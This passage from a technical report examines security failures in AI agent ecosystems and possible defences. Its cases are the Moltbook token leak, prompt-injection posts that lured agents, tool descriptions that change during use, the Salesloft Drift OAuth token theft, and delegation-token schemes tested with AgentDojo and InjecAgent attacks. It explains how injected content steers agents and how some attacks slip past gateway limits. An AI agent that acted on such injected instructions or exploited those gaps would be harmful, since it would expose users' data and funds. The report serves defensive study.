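Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that about 12% of entries changed in some way within 30 days. If the manufacturer used 20 typical servers, it would have two or three changed entries to review each month. That is manageable, but the review would miss a change like the one in Deadbugz because the registry stores only a short description of each server. Kraishan found that none of the registry's 72,606 version records contained the tool definitions that a model reads.

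### Moltbook: a key for every agent

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post there, read one another's posts and exchange private messages. Moltbook gave each agent a token to prove its identity and stored the tokens in a database hosted by Supabase.

The website's public code contained a key to this database. This is normal for Supabase, where the key identifies the project and separate rules determine what each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone who copied the key had full access. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found the key within minutes by examining the site as an ordinary visitor.

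Moltbook's database held 1.5 million agent tokens and 35,000 email addresses. It also held 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys for other companies' services, including OpenAI's. An outsider with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent, because the token was genuine and Moltbook would accept it. Outsiders could also change existing posts without a token, as Wiz showed by editing one without logging in.

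Moltbook closed the last gap on 1 February, just over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Its first repair protected the tokens but left posts open to editing. Wiz reports no theft or tampering by others, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so it was not hard to discover.

Hostile posts were already common on Moltbook. Simula Research Laboratory's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) counted 506 prompt injection attacks in 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January, roughly one for every 45 items. An ordinary account was enough to post an injection, so the count does not show that anyone used the database flaw. It also does not show how many agents followed the injected instructions.

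*When Agents Talk* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 18.28% of 228,684 posts, but this includes toxic and manipulative posts as well as malicious ones. The study also found a campaign that published 1,018 posts in one minute, all containing an injection.

The Decoder reports that agents acted on what they read in a harmless experiment by Zenity Labs, in which posts with links drew more than 1,000 agent endpoints to the researchers' website within a week. Posts that told a story worked, while crude injections did not. An attacker who could rewrite a popular agent's posts would have had a large audience and a trusted name, and a filter that looked only for obvious commands might have missed the attack.

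### Which defence catches which failure

| Failure | Verified namespace | Pinned version | Description hash | Public log of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the host (Smithery) | No | No | Only if the intruder changes a description | Only if the intruder publishes a new version |
| Malicious new version (postmark-mcp) | Shows that the publisher is not Postmark | Yes, for users who pinned an earlier version | No, because the description stayed the same | Yes, after release |
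| Descriptions that change in use (Deadbugz) | No | No | Yes | No, because the registry entry stays the same |
| Leaked member keys (Moltbook) | No | No | No | Could show edited posts, but not copied tokens |

A *namespace* is the part of a server's name that identifies its publisher. With verified namespaces, phanpak could have listed the copied package under that username but not under Postmark's domain. Verification helps users who know which domain belongs to Postmark. It doesn't stop a developer who publishes under their own name and later turns hostile, or someone who buys an expired domain and can then pass the check as its new owner.

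*Pinning* means running one exact version until somebody deliberately changes it. This is harder than it sounds because a program also depends on other packages. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that one pinned tool server at the security company Corelight ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. The launcher kept the server at the chosen version but downloaded newer versions of the server's dependencies.

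Corelight then froze every package for five servers, and nothing changed over the next 457 launches. But frozen software misses security fixes, so somebody has to keep checking for them. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones the launcher would have installed that day. Freezing packages also cannot control what runs on a remote server such as productivity-suite, because its operator decides that.

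A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. In practice, a change to the data produces a different hash. For tool descriptions, the check could work as follows:

1. When the manufacturer approves a tool server, the agent's software converts the tool definitions to canonical form and stores their hash.
2. Whenever the server sends its definitions again, the software calculates a new hash before the model reads them.
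3. If the hashes differ, the software holds back the new definitions and asks a person to approve them.

Fogel recommends this kind of check, with renewed approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions. It would have caught Deadbugz after the third call. The hash would also have to cover the ready-made prompts a server can offer, because productivity-suite changed those too. A hash could not cover the results of tool calls, which are supposed to vary, so an attacker could put the same instructions in a summary instead.

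Description hashes also don't protect against a program that causes harm before the agent uses it. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes tool servers that posed as cryptocurrency exchange tools. These servers started malware on Windows computers before the agent made its first tool call, and pinning them would only have kept the malware in place.

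A public log records each new version in a way that the publisher cannot quietly alter. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose certificates that an authority should not have issued. npm's public version history offers part of this benefit because outsiders can compare each release with the previous one. Koi says its software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed. But OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public warning about the package, appeared nine days after the malicious release. A log helps limit an attack only if somebody watches it and users hear about the problem quickly.

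Bharti's results suggest rechecking a registry entry whenever its hash changes and occasionally reviewing every entry. The hash-triggered checks would have meant about 39 checks a day across the whole registry. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often instead would have caught only about a fifth of later description changes among servers already in the registry.

Smithery and Moltbook needed different measures to protect their keys. Smithery could have confined each build to its own repository and given the build machine a token that could only store images. Its customers could have limited their losses by using short-lived OAuth tokens. Moltbook could have stored only a hash of each agent's token, so that a thief who read the database could not use the hashes to log in. An outsider with write access could still have replaced a stored hash with the hash of their own token.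 If agents signed their posts with private keys kept only on their own machines, readers could detect forged posts, provided they got the matching public keys from somewhere other than Moltbook's database.

### What registries verify today

The official MCP registry opened as a preview in September 2025 and was still a preview in July 2026, according to its documentation. It verifies who controls a name. According to Model Context Protocol, a publisher who logs in through GitHub gets a name that begins with their GitHub account, and a publisher who proves control of a domain can use that domain. Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026) also includes a check that the publisher owns the package behind the entry.

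The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry leaves the inspection of server code to package indexes such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says the maintainers remove malware when they find it, but tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers do not remove servers just for having security vulnerabilities.

Even removing an entry has a limited effect. The maintainers mark it as deleted, but its details usually remain available through the registry's interface, and each marketplace decides whether to remove its copy. An agent that already has the server's address can keep using it.

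Stronger checks are still in development. According to Model Context Protocol, the work of MCP's security group includes ways to establish a server's identity before a client uses it, including signed statements. These could tie a name to a particular program more firmly than a namespace does, but they would have the same limits as signed agent cards.

Some marketplaces do more than the official registry to check the servers they list, so OX Security is too sweeping when it argues that MCP marketplaces have no equivalent of the scanner Google introduced for Android apps in 2012. *Registry-level MCP security* (2025) describes how Smithery began scanning its listed servers in April 2025 and rescanning them in case their descriptions changed. A scan of descriptions could not have detected the flaw that GitGuardian found in Smithery's build machine two months later. Docker (2025) ties every tool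 server it builds for its own catalogue to a specific commit, a fixed snapshot of the source code. This lets users see which code Docker built, though someone still has to review it.

A2A does not define a standard registry, so agent directories have no common minimum standard for listings. A company that uses a directory has to ask its operator what a listing proves. A listing on Moltbook proved very little. Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and that Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI program or a person with a script.

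## One integrator holding many customers' tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach

The agent tokens that Moltbook leaked worked only on Moltbook. An *integrator* is a company whose product connects to its customers' accounts at other services, so it holds tokens for those accounts. A break-in at an integrator can therefore expose data that the integrator never stored. In August 2025, attackers used tokens from the integrator Salesloft, a sales software company, to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, a cloud service for customer records.

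Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Cloudflare used it to let any visitor contact the company, and kept its customer records and support tickets in Salesforce (Cloudflare, 2025). Companies typically connect Drift to such systems to track their dealings with customers, according to The Record. An administrator made the connection by logging in to Salesforce and approving Drift's access. Drift kept the resulting OAuth tokens so it could continue working without another login.

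SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that these tokens were on Salesloft's side of the connection. The safety of customers' Salesforce data therefore also depended on Salesloft's cloud, though most customers probably thought of Drift as just another approved Salesforce app.

### From a GitHub account to customers' data

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated the breach:

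1. From March to June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows.
2. They explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. At some point they also copied secrets from environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs.
3. They entered Drift's environment at AWS and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.
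4. They used the tokens to read customers' data.

According to SpecterOps, the attackers were able to move from GitHub to AWS because Salesloft managed its deployment secrets in GitHub. That fits Mandiant's findings, but CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into either system. Salesloft did not explain this in its summary of the completed investigation either.

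*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the attack, dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers queried records of customers, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that the attackers' main aim was to collect such credentials.

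Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The losses varied. Workday (2025), which sells personnel and finance software, lost business contacts, basic support case information and some event logs, but no attachments. Cloudflare lost the text of its support cases. In that text it found 104 of its own API tokens, pasted by customers who were asking for help and may never have heard of Drift.

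### One token at Salesforce

Cloudflare's report describes how the attackers used one stolen credential. They first used it at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Over the next two days they studied the structure of the support cases and looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests, apparently to stay below them. On 17 August they switched to a new network address and exported the cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job 24 seconds later, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

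| Check | Result for the stolen token |
|---|---|
| TLS | Passes, because the attackers connect to the real Salesforce |
| Validity | Passes, because Salesforce issued the token and nobody has cancelled it |
| Audience | Passes, because the token is for Salesforce |
| Scope | Passes, because Drift's access covers support cases |
| Single sign-on and multi-factor login | Never runs, because the administrator completed the login when connecting Drift |
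| Network address | No effective limit |
| Sender binding | Missing |

The token was a bearer token, so it worked for the attackers as it had for Drift. They did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

Narrower token scopes would have reduced the loss. A chat agent that only records new enquiries does not need to read old support tickets, let alone export all of them. The Cloud Security Alliance says companies often gave Drift excessive permissions without a proper review.

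### The same theft, blocked by an address list

Okta, which sells login and identity software, also used Drift. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attackers tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This is unusually good evidence for a defence, since the attackers used a token from the same theft against the same service as in the successful breaches. Okta also credits a Salesforce feature rather than one of its own products.

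Restricting an integrator's access by IP address requires the integrator to share its addresses and the platform to enforce the limit. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Drift had published its address ranges before the attack and that Salesforce lets customers restrict API access by address. According to CyberScoop, many companies don't set such limits because the work is manual and needs input from every supplier. Okta also had to route its employees' connections through a company network with fixed addresses.

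Sophos (2025) had a simpler protection. The security company used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce.

An address list cannot stop an attacker who sends requests from inside the integrator's own systems.

### Tying the token to a key

*Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (DPoP) is an extension to OAuth that makes a stolen token useless without a matching private key. For Drift, it would have worked as follows:

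1. Drift generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it requests an access token, it signs a short statement with the private key. Salesforce ties the new token to the public key's fingerprint.
3. For each later request, Drift signs a fresh statement that covers the type of request, its web address, the time and a hash of the token.
4. Salesforce verifies the signature and checks that the key matches the token.

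With mutual TLS, Drift would instead prove on each connection that it held the private key for its certificate, and Salesforce would compare that certificate with the one tied to the token. Either method would have stopped the login on 12 August if the attackers had held only an access token.

But the attackers also stole *refresh tokens*, which a client exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Under the DPoP standard, a client that authenticates with its own secret can use a refresh token with a new key. An attacker with the refresh token and Drift's client secret could therefore obtain an access token tied to the attacker's own key. To prevent this, Drift would also have to authenticate with a private key that the attacker could not copy.

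It would therefore have mattered a great deal where Drift kept its private keys. The attackers copied secrets from environment variables, so they would also have taken any private key stored there. Drift could instead have kept the key in a hardware module that signs statements but never releases the key.

Even then, an intruder who can run code inside Drift's systems may be able to get signatures from the module. The attack would have to go through those systems, and it would normally end when Salesloft removed the intruder. An attacker could try to prepare signed statements for later use, but Salesforce could block this by requiring each one to include a recent value chosen by Salesforce. Salesloft would have had more chances to notice the attackers if they had needed to stay inside Drift's systems, though it had already missed them in its GitHub account for months.

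A 2026 breach at Klue, which sells information about business competitors, shows why this limit matters. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to plant code in the service that connects Klue to its customers' accounts. The code collected OAuth tokens, including some for Salesforce. Code in that position might also have been able to use a signing key.

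Accounts differ on how the attackers then reached the customers' data. Klue says Salesforce noticed suspicious activity coming from Klue's integration service, while FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, says in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) that the attackers used the tokens to access Salesforce directly. An address list and a key-bound token could both have helped if the requests came from the attackers' machines, but neither would necessarily have stopped requests from Klue's own service.

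### Who could cancel the tokens

Salesforce, Salesloft and the customer could each cut off Drift's access to the customer's Salesforce account, but customers were the last to learn that they needed to.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | The thefts from Salesforce accounts begin |
| 17 August | The attackers export Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
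| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare. Workday learns of the problem and invalidates Drift's tokens itself |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and revokes its client ID and secrets |
| 26–29 August | Cloudflare replaces the API tokens it finds in the stolen text |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email integration |
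| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

Salesloft reported in its first notice that it had detected a problem on 20 August. IT Brew (2025) gives the same date but credits Salesforce with the discovery, probably by mistake, since it appears to be quoting Salesloft's notice. The tokens had worked for 12 days by the time they were cancelled, and the attackers had taken Cloudflare's data three days before the cancellation.

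Salesloft managed the client keys centrally, so it could quickly invalidate every affected OAuth token by replacing those keys. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with ordinary API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the service that issued it.

Deciding which tokens to cancel was harder. Salesloft at first said the incident did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Google then found that on 9 August the attackers had used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers who had relied on Salesloft's first notice lost eight days in which they could have cancelled their other Drift tokens.

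Okta recommends a shared standard that would let companies report security events to one another in real time and revoke tokens across applications. This might have eliminated the three days between Salesloft's action and the warning to Cloudflare. The delay mattered because cancelling Drift's access did not protect the 104 API tokens, although Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. But the standard would not have shortened the 12 days before the theft was discovered, because companies would still have had to notice it before they could report it.

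Better monitoring at Salesforce or at the customers might have shortened that period. The attackers spent about four and a half days in Cloudflare's account before the export, and Salesloft says all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known list of IP addresses. An alert on the first unfamiliar address would have left time to act, while an alert triggered only by a large export would have left about three minutes. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since added near-real-time detection of suspicious behaviour by connected applications.

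Klue responded much faster, disabling the affected service and replacing its OAuth credentials on 12 June 2026, the day after the attacker planted the code. Klue credits a warning from Salesforce, whereas Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, says the security company ReliaQuest detected the activity first and alerted Klue. Even so, more than a dozen organisations confirmed that the breach had affected them, according to FINRA. Cancelling credentials within about a day is still too slow when an attacker can export data in minutes.

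### What Drift's AI had to do with it

The attackers stole stored credentials without manipulating Drift's chat agent, and a calendar or newsletter tool with the same Salesforce access would have worked just as well for them. The breach is therefore not evidence that agents are easy to mislead, and training a model to resist prompt injection would not have prevented it. Gainsight, whose product also connects to Salesforce, suffered a similar theft of tokens in October 2025, which Okta says exposed more than 200 organisations.

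The case shows the danger of a common way to build agents. An agent that works across a user's email, files and customer records needs access to all of them, and its operator often stores the tokens. The broader the agent's job, the harder it is to keep the tokens' scope narrow. An agent may also be harder to monitor than a chat integration, because its requests depend on its task, while a chat integration makes much the same requests every day.

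The closest well-documented agent case of 2026 began at Context.ai, whose office software let AI agents act in users' other applications. In its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai says an intruder entered its AWS environment in March and probably stole some users' OAuth tokens. Vercel, a web hosting company, was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the software "Allow All" permissions.

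The attacker used one of the tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then moved through the employee's Google and Vercel accounts into the company's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables. The attack affected only variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Neither company reports that anyone manipulated an agent.

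Context.ai partly blames Vercel's settings, which let an employee grant such broad access. Context.ai has an interest in saying so, but requiring an administrator to approve new applications could have stopped the grant. A company cannot vet an integrator, or restrict the addresses it can use, without knowing that an employee has connected it.

Context.ai also missed part of the theft. In March it hired the security company CrowdStrike, notified one customer and closed the affected product, but it realised only in April, with information from Vercel, that tokens had been stolen. Shutting down its servers would not by itself have cancelled tokens that Google had issued. Since Context.ai was closing the product anyway, it could have cancelled every user's tokens in March without waiting for proof of theft, and nobody would have needed to reconnect.

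## Delegation tokens as a defence: what they prove and what they cannot

A key-bound token shows which program is using it. A service at the end of a chain of agents also needs to determine whose authority that program is using and how much of it the earlier agents passed on. Delegation tokens can carry this information.

### Two tokens in, one token out

The basic mechanism is *token exchange*, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues defined in the standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* in 2020. Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer wants the purchasing agent to place an order on the buyer's behalf:

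1. The buyer logs in, and the agent receives a token that identifies the buyer. This is the *subject token*.
2. The agent sends the subject token to the manufacturer's authorization server, together with a token that identifies the agent itself, the *actor token*. It names the service it wants to use and can ask for a narrower scope.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this buyer. The subject token can name the party that may do so, but this is optional.
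4. The server issues a new token with the buyer as its subject and the agent as its *actor*.

The receiving service can then apply rules to both the buyer and the agent. For example, it could let the buyer place large orders directly but cap the orders an agent places. If the agent sends only the subject token, the new token identifies the buyer alone, and the service cannot tell whether the buyer or the agent placed an order. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, even though the authorization server has allowed it.

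A later agent can exchange the token again, and the server can record the earlier actors in the new token. However, the standard forbids services from using this history to decide access. They may consider only the token's main contents and the current actor. If the manufacturer distrusts an agent two steps back, its authorization server has to refuse the exchange.

Cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel the tokens made from it, so short lifetimes matter. One token in the standard's examples lasts a minute.

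The two input tokens may also come from unrelated tasks. A compromised intermediary could combine a user's token with an agent's token that does not belong with it, according to a February 2026 post to the OAuth working group that Ayesha quotes in a reply. Validating each token separately would not reveal the mismatch.

### A €500 limit and a €300 payment

Suppose the buyer lets the purchasing agent spend up to €500 on sample bearings from one supplier. The purchasing agent lets an ordering agent spend up to €200 of this, and the ordering agent delegates the payment to a payment agent. All three agents belong to the manufacturer. The payment agent reads a misleading invoice and tries to pay €300.

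An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "payments", and each service decides what its labels mean. A token needs structured details to specify a supplier and an amount, and the OAuth extension *Rich Authorization Requests* defines a format for them.

| Request | Who checks it | What the verifier checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer grants €500 | Authorization server | The buyer's login and approval | A token for the purchasing agent, up to €500 |
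| The purchasing agent passes on €200 | Authorization server | Both input tokens, the delegation policy, and that €200 is within €500 | A token for the ordering agent, up to €200 |
| The ordering agent passes on €200 | Authorization server | The same, and that €200 is within €200 | A token for the payment agent, up to €200 |
| The payment agent tries to pay €300 | Payment server | Signature, expiry, audience, current actor, supplier and amount | The server refuses, because €300 exceeds €200 |

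The last check does not depend on the buyer's original €500. The payment agent cannot get a €300 token either, because the authorization server would compare that amount with the €200 in the token the agent presents.

This works only if the manufacturer sets up its authorization server to make these comparisons, since the standard allows narrowing but does not require it. The purchasing agent also has to request the smaller token before passing anything on. If it forwards the €500 token and leaves the exchange to the ordering agent, the ordering agent can request a token for the full €500.

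Payments that are each within a limit can still add up to more than the buyer intended. The payment agent could make two payments of €150, each within its limit, or the purchasing agent could give three agents a limit of €200 each, allowing them to spend €600 in total. A signed token cannot record how much has already been spent, so the payment server would need to keep a running total for the buyer's original grant, and every token in the chain would need to identify that grant.

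### When the chain enters another organisation

Suppose the last agent instead has to place the order at the supplier's own server, which does not accept the manufacturer's tokens. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to cross this boundary:

1. The agent exchanges its token at the manufacturer's authorization server for a signed grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server.
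2. It presents the grant to the supplier's authorization server.
3. That server verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key, confirms that it is the intended recipient and works out who the buyer is. It must refuse if it cannot identify the buyer.
4. It issues its own token, which the agent uses to place the order.

The supplier has to trust that the key belongs to the manufacturer and that the manufacturer's server is authorised to issue such grants. The supplier has no independent evidence that the buyer agreed to anything. An intruder who controls the manufacturer's authorization server could sign a grant for €50,000 in any employee's name, and the supplier's signature check would pass. The supplier can limit the damage by setting its own ceiling on this customer's orders.

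Both authorization servers can also add, change or remove information along the way. This can be necessary, for example when usernames differ between the two companies. In another of the draft's examples, a bank tells a payment company about a customer's $10,000 transaction limit but withholds the account type. But the draft does not define a format for this information, so the manufacturer and the supplier have to agree in advance on what "€200" means. If the manufacturer intends it as a total and the supplier's server applies it to each order, the limit fails even though no one has forged a token.

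The grant itself is a bearer token. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest short lifetimes, single use and client authentication to make a stolen grant less useful. They also recommend limiting each grant to a single audience.

The supplier cannot see how €500 became €200, because the list of actors does not include the limit set at each step. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a signed record of every delegation and its limits. The delegating agent can also sign the record, which makes it harder for the authorization server to invent a step or for the agent to deny one later.

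In a negotiation, however, the full record would show the supplier that the buyer was willing to spend €500. The manufacturer would do better to keep the record for its own auditors and send the supplier only the final limit.

### What agent frameworks provide by default

In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), Dantuluri and Sundi examine how much of this protection existing systems offer. They assume an attacker controls everything the model writes. A system passes if the agent still cannot exceed the authority it received, a stolen credential does not work elsewhere, and the records show who delegated what.

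The paper derives eight requirements from four threats: confused deputies, stolen tokens, agents that gain extra permissions, and compromised sub-agents. It then assesses three frameworks for building agents and MCP's authorization rules. The LangGraph assessment used a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of the model. The assessments of CrewAI and AutoGen were based on their code, and the assessment of MCP was based on its July 2026 specification.

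| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each delegation to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Allow each step only to narrow authority | No | No |
| Tie credentials to their holder | No | Partly |
| Use short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Replace keys and secrets automatically | No | Partly |
| Revoke authority promptly | No | Partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | No | No |
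| Make access decisions outside the model | No | Partly |

In their default settings, the three frameworks failed against all four threats. MCP did slightly better because its audience rules limit where a stolen token works. Dantuluri and Sundi note that none of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the result shows what developers have to add rather than a bug in each product.

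Some of the ratings are debatable. A second table in the same paper compares nine standards and technologies, and MCP gets no credit for replacing keys or revoking authority but partial credit for its logs. The main finding does not depend on those ratings, since none of the nine meets every requirement by itself.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a *broker*, a program that issues a narrower token at each delegation and checks every tool call. It blocked their four test attacks and 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad token. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

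The figure of 1.5 mostly reflects how narrow the simulated tasks were. It confirms that the broker enforces the limits it receives, but not that a company could write limits that tight for real work. The tests did not use a live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

The broker would also need changes before two companies could use it. It signs tokens with a secret that only it holds, and anyone who can verify such a signature can also create one. The supplier would therefore have to ask the manufacturer's broker to check each token, or the broker would have to use public-key signatures.

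### Limits on the whole task

A narrow token applies to one request at a time. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the independent researcher Muruaga proposes limits that also take account of what the agents have already done. At the start of a task, trusted software creates a signed *envelope* that lists the permitted resources (*R*), types of action (*A*) and classes of data (*D*), along with forbidden combinations of actions (*X*). When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the first agent's scope with the limits of the second agent's role:

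(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The second agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes and inherits the prohibitions from both. The budget already used also carries over, so delegation cannot reset the count.

A gateway outside the model then allows an action only if it passes six checks:

1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain.
2. The action is within its scope and budget, and does not complete a forbidden combination.
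3. The request belongs to this task and session.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
5. The log is available to record the action.
6. The action fits the purpose the user declared at the start.

The second check, which is the most distinctive, blocks forbidden sequences of actions. The purchasing agent may need to read rival bids for one task and email suppliers for another. If the manufacturer forbids the combination, an agent that has read the bids can no longer send external email in that session. Longer forbidden sequences catch less direct routes, such as copying the bids into a new file and sending that file.

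Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can cause a prohibited outcome if the forbidden combinations cover every such outcome and the gateway handles requests one at a time.

The tests used public collections of attacks on agents. For InjecAgent, Muruaga checked whether the rules would block each attacker's tool call. For AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the attack did not depend on fooling the model.

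| Attack | Success without the limits | Success with the limits |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: data or money sent to an attacker | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The InjecAgent baseline is 100% by design, so it does not measure how often these attacks work on models. In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded despite the limits. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's real task, such as creating a calendar event, and the other four exploited a missing rule.

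The limits also blocked useful work. Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, agents completed the user's task about 84% of the time without the limits. That rate fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions.

Muruaga's threat model lets the attacker fully control one party in the chain, such as an agent or a tool server, but assumes that the gateway and its supporting systems remain honest. Muruaga argues that even if several parties are compromised, delegation cannot widen authority and forbidden combinations are still blocked within each session. But the attackers can divide the work between sessions. One agent could read the rival bids in the morning, and another could email them in the afternoon. In Muruaga's own tests, the gateway let an attack of this kind through because its history covers only one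 session.

This assumption is harder to defend between companies. A single break-in at the supplier could compromise several of its agents, and the manufacturer's gateway has no record of what they do among themselves. A shared history would require a gateway that both companies trust, and the LiteLLM attacks show the danger of relying on such a gateway.

### Harmful requests within the limits

The main objection to delegation tokens is that a harmful request within the granted scope still passes the checks. If a misled payment agent spends €190 on the wrong bearings from the right supplier, every check in the €500 example succeeds. The token caps the loss at €200, but it cannot prove that the buyer would have wanted this purchase.

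In Muruaga's results for direct harm, about 308 of the 510 attacks got through because each needed only one permitted action. Dantuluri and Sundi say their broker blocks confused deputies, which they define as agents that have the authority and use it in a way nobody intended. But the broker can stop such an agent only when the misuse falls outside the agent's narrowed task.

One response is to narrow the token's scope further, to a single operation. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes an early draft that lets a service refuse a request, such as a $5,000 transfer, until somebody approves it. The service returns a signed description of the operation. The authorization server shows it to the right person and, after approval, issues a token for that operation only. The agent cannot alter the description, and unlike in the ServiceNow attack, the request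 for approval does not go to whoever is chatting with the agent.

Exact tokens cause more interruptions, which make careless approval more likely. They also stop working when the details change slightly. If freight adds €5 to the approved price, the agent needs a new approval.

Rules on the whole sequence of actions, such as Muruaga's, catch some harm that looks innocent one step at a time, but they don't stop a single harmful payment. Someone has to write the rules, although each test domain needed only three to nine forbidden pairs and at most eight longer sequences. Omissions are serious, because removing one pair let 39.9% of InjecAgent's data thefts succeed. The rules also block legitimate work that uses a forbidden combination, which partly explains why agents completed fewer tasks.

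Tracking where data came from can help with that payment. Dantuluri and Sundi describe two systems that do this. CaMeL works out a plan from the user's request and holds the agent to it, while FIDES labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces rules on where it can go. Under such rules, an account number from a stranger's email could not become the destination of a payment.

As in the ADK case, the labels have to stay attached when agents rewrite the text. Some legitimate tasks also depend on outside text. For instance, the amount the manufacturer pays has to depend on a price the supplier sends. Each such case needs an exception or a separate check, and a hostile supplier can exploit one that is too loose.

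Dantuluri and Sundi give no figure for the useful work these systems block. Muruaga simulated a basic version that tracked data sensitivity. It let through 1.7% of InjecAgent's data-theft attacks and 59.2% of its direct-harm attacks, almost the same rates as Muruaga's own method. The simulation left out much of the detail about how data moves, so a full system might do better.

Narrower tokens are the best first defence for the purchasing agent, because the payment server can enforce an amount and a supplier without judging what the model has read. Tracking where account numbers come from would be a sensible next step. Neither would detect that €190 is too much for the bearings, because that requires a price from a source other than the supplier.

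### Which standards companies can use

DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual proposals for the OAuth working group. Anyone can submit one, and most have no formal standing at the IETF.

| Standard or draft | Purpose | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Identify the user and the agent in one token | Finished in 2020 |
| Identity chaining | Carry identity and permissions to another organisation | Approved, and awaiting publication in August 2026 |
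| Identity assertion grant | Let a company's login service arrange access to another company's application | Working-group draft of May 2026, already in use |
| Transaction tokens | Carry the details of a request within one organisation | Working-group draft of March 2026 |
| Transaction tokens across organisations | Turn those details into a grant for a partner | Individual proposal |
| Approval of a single operation | Let a service demand approval before it acts | Individual proposal |
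| Verifiable delegation chains | Preserve and check each step of a delegation | Several individual proposals from 2026 |

The identity chaining entry is based on the IETF's page for the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues, and the transaction tokens entry comes from the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*.

The *identity assertion grant* has gone furthest in practice. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) builds it on identity chaining. The employer's login service signs a grant that identifies the employee and the client application, and the client presents it to the other company's authorization server. That server already trusts the login service for single sign-on, so it can issue a token without showing the employee a consent page, though it still applies its own rules.

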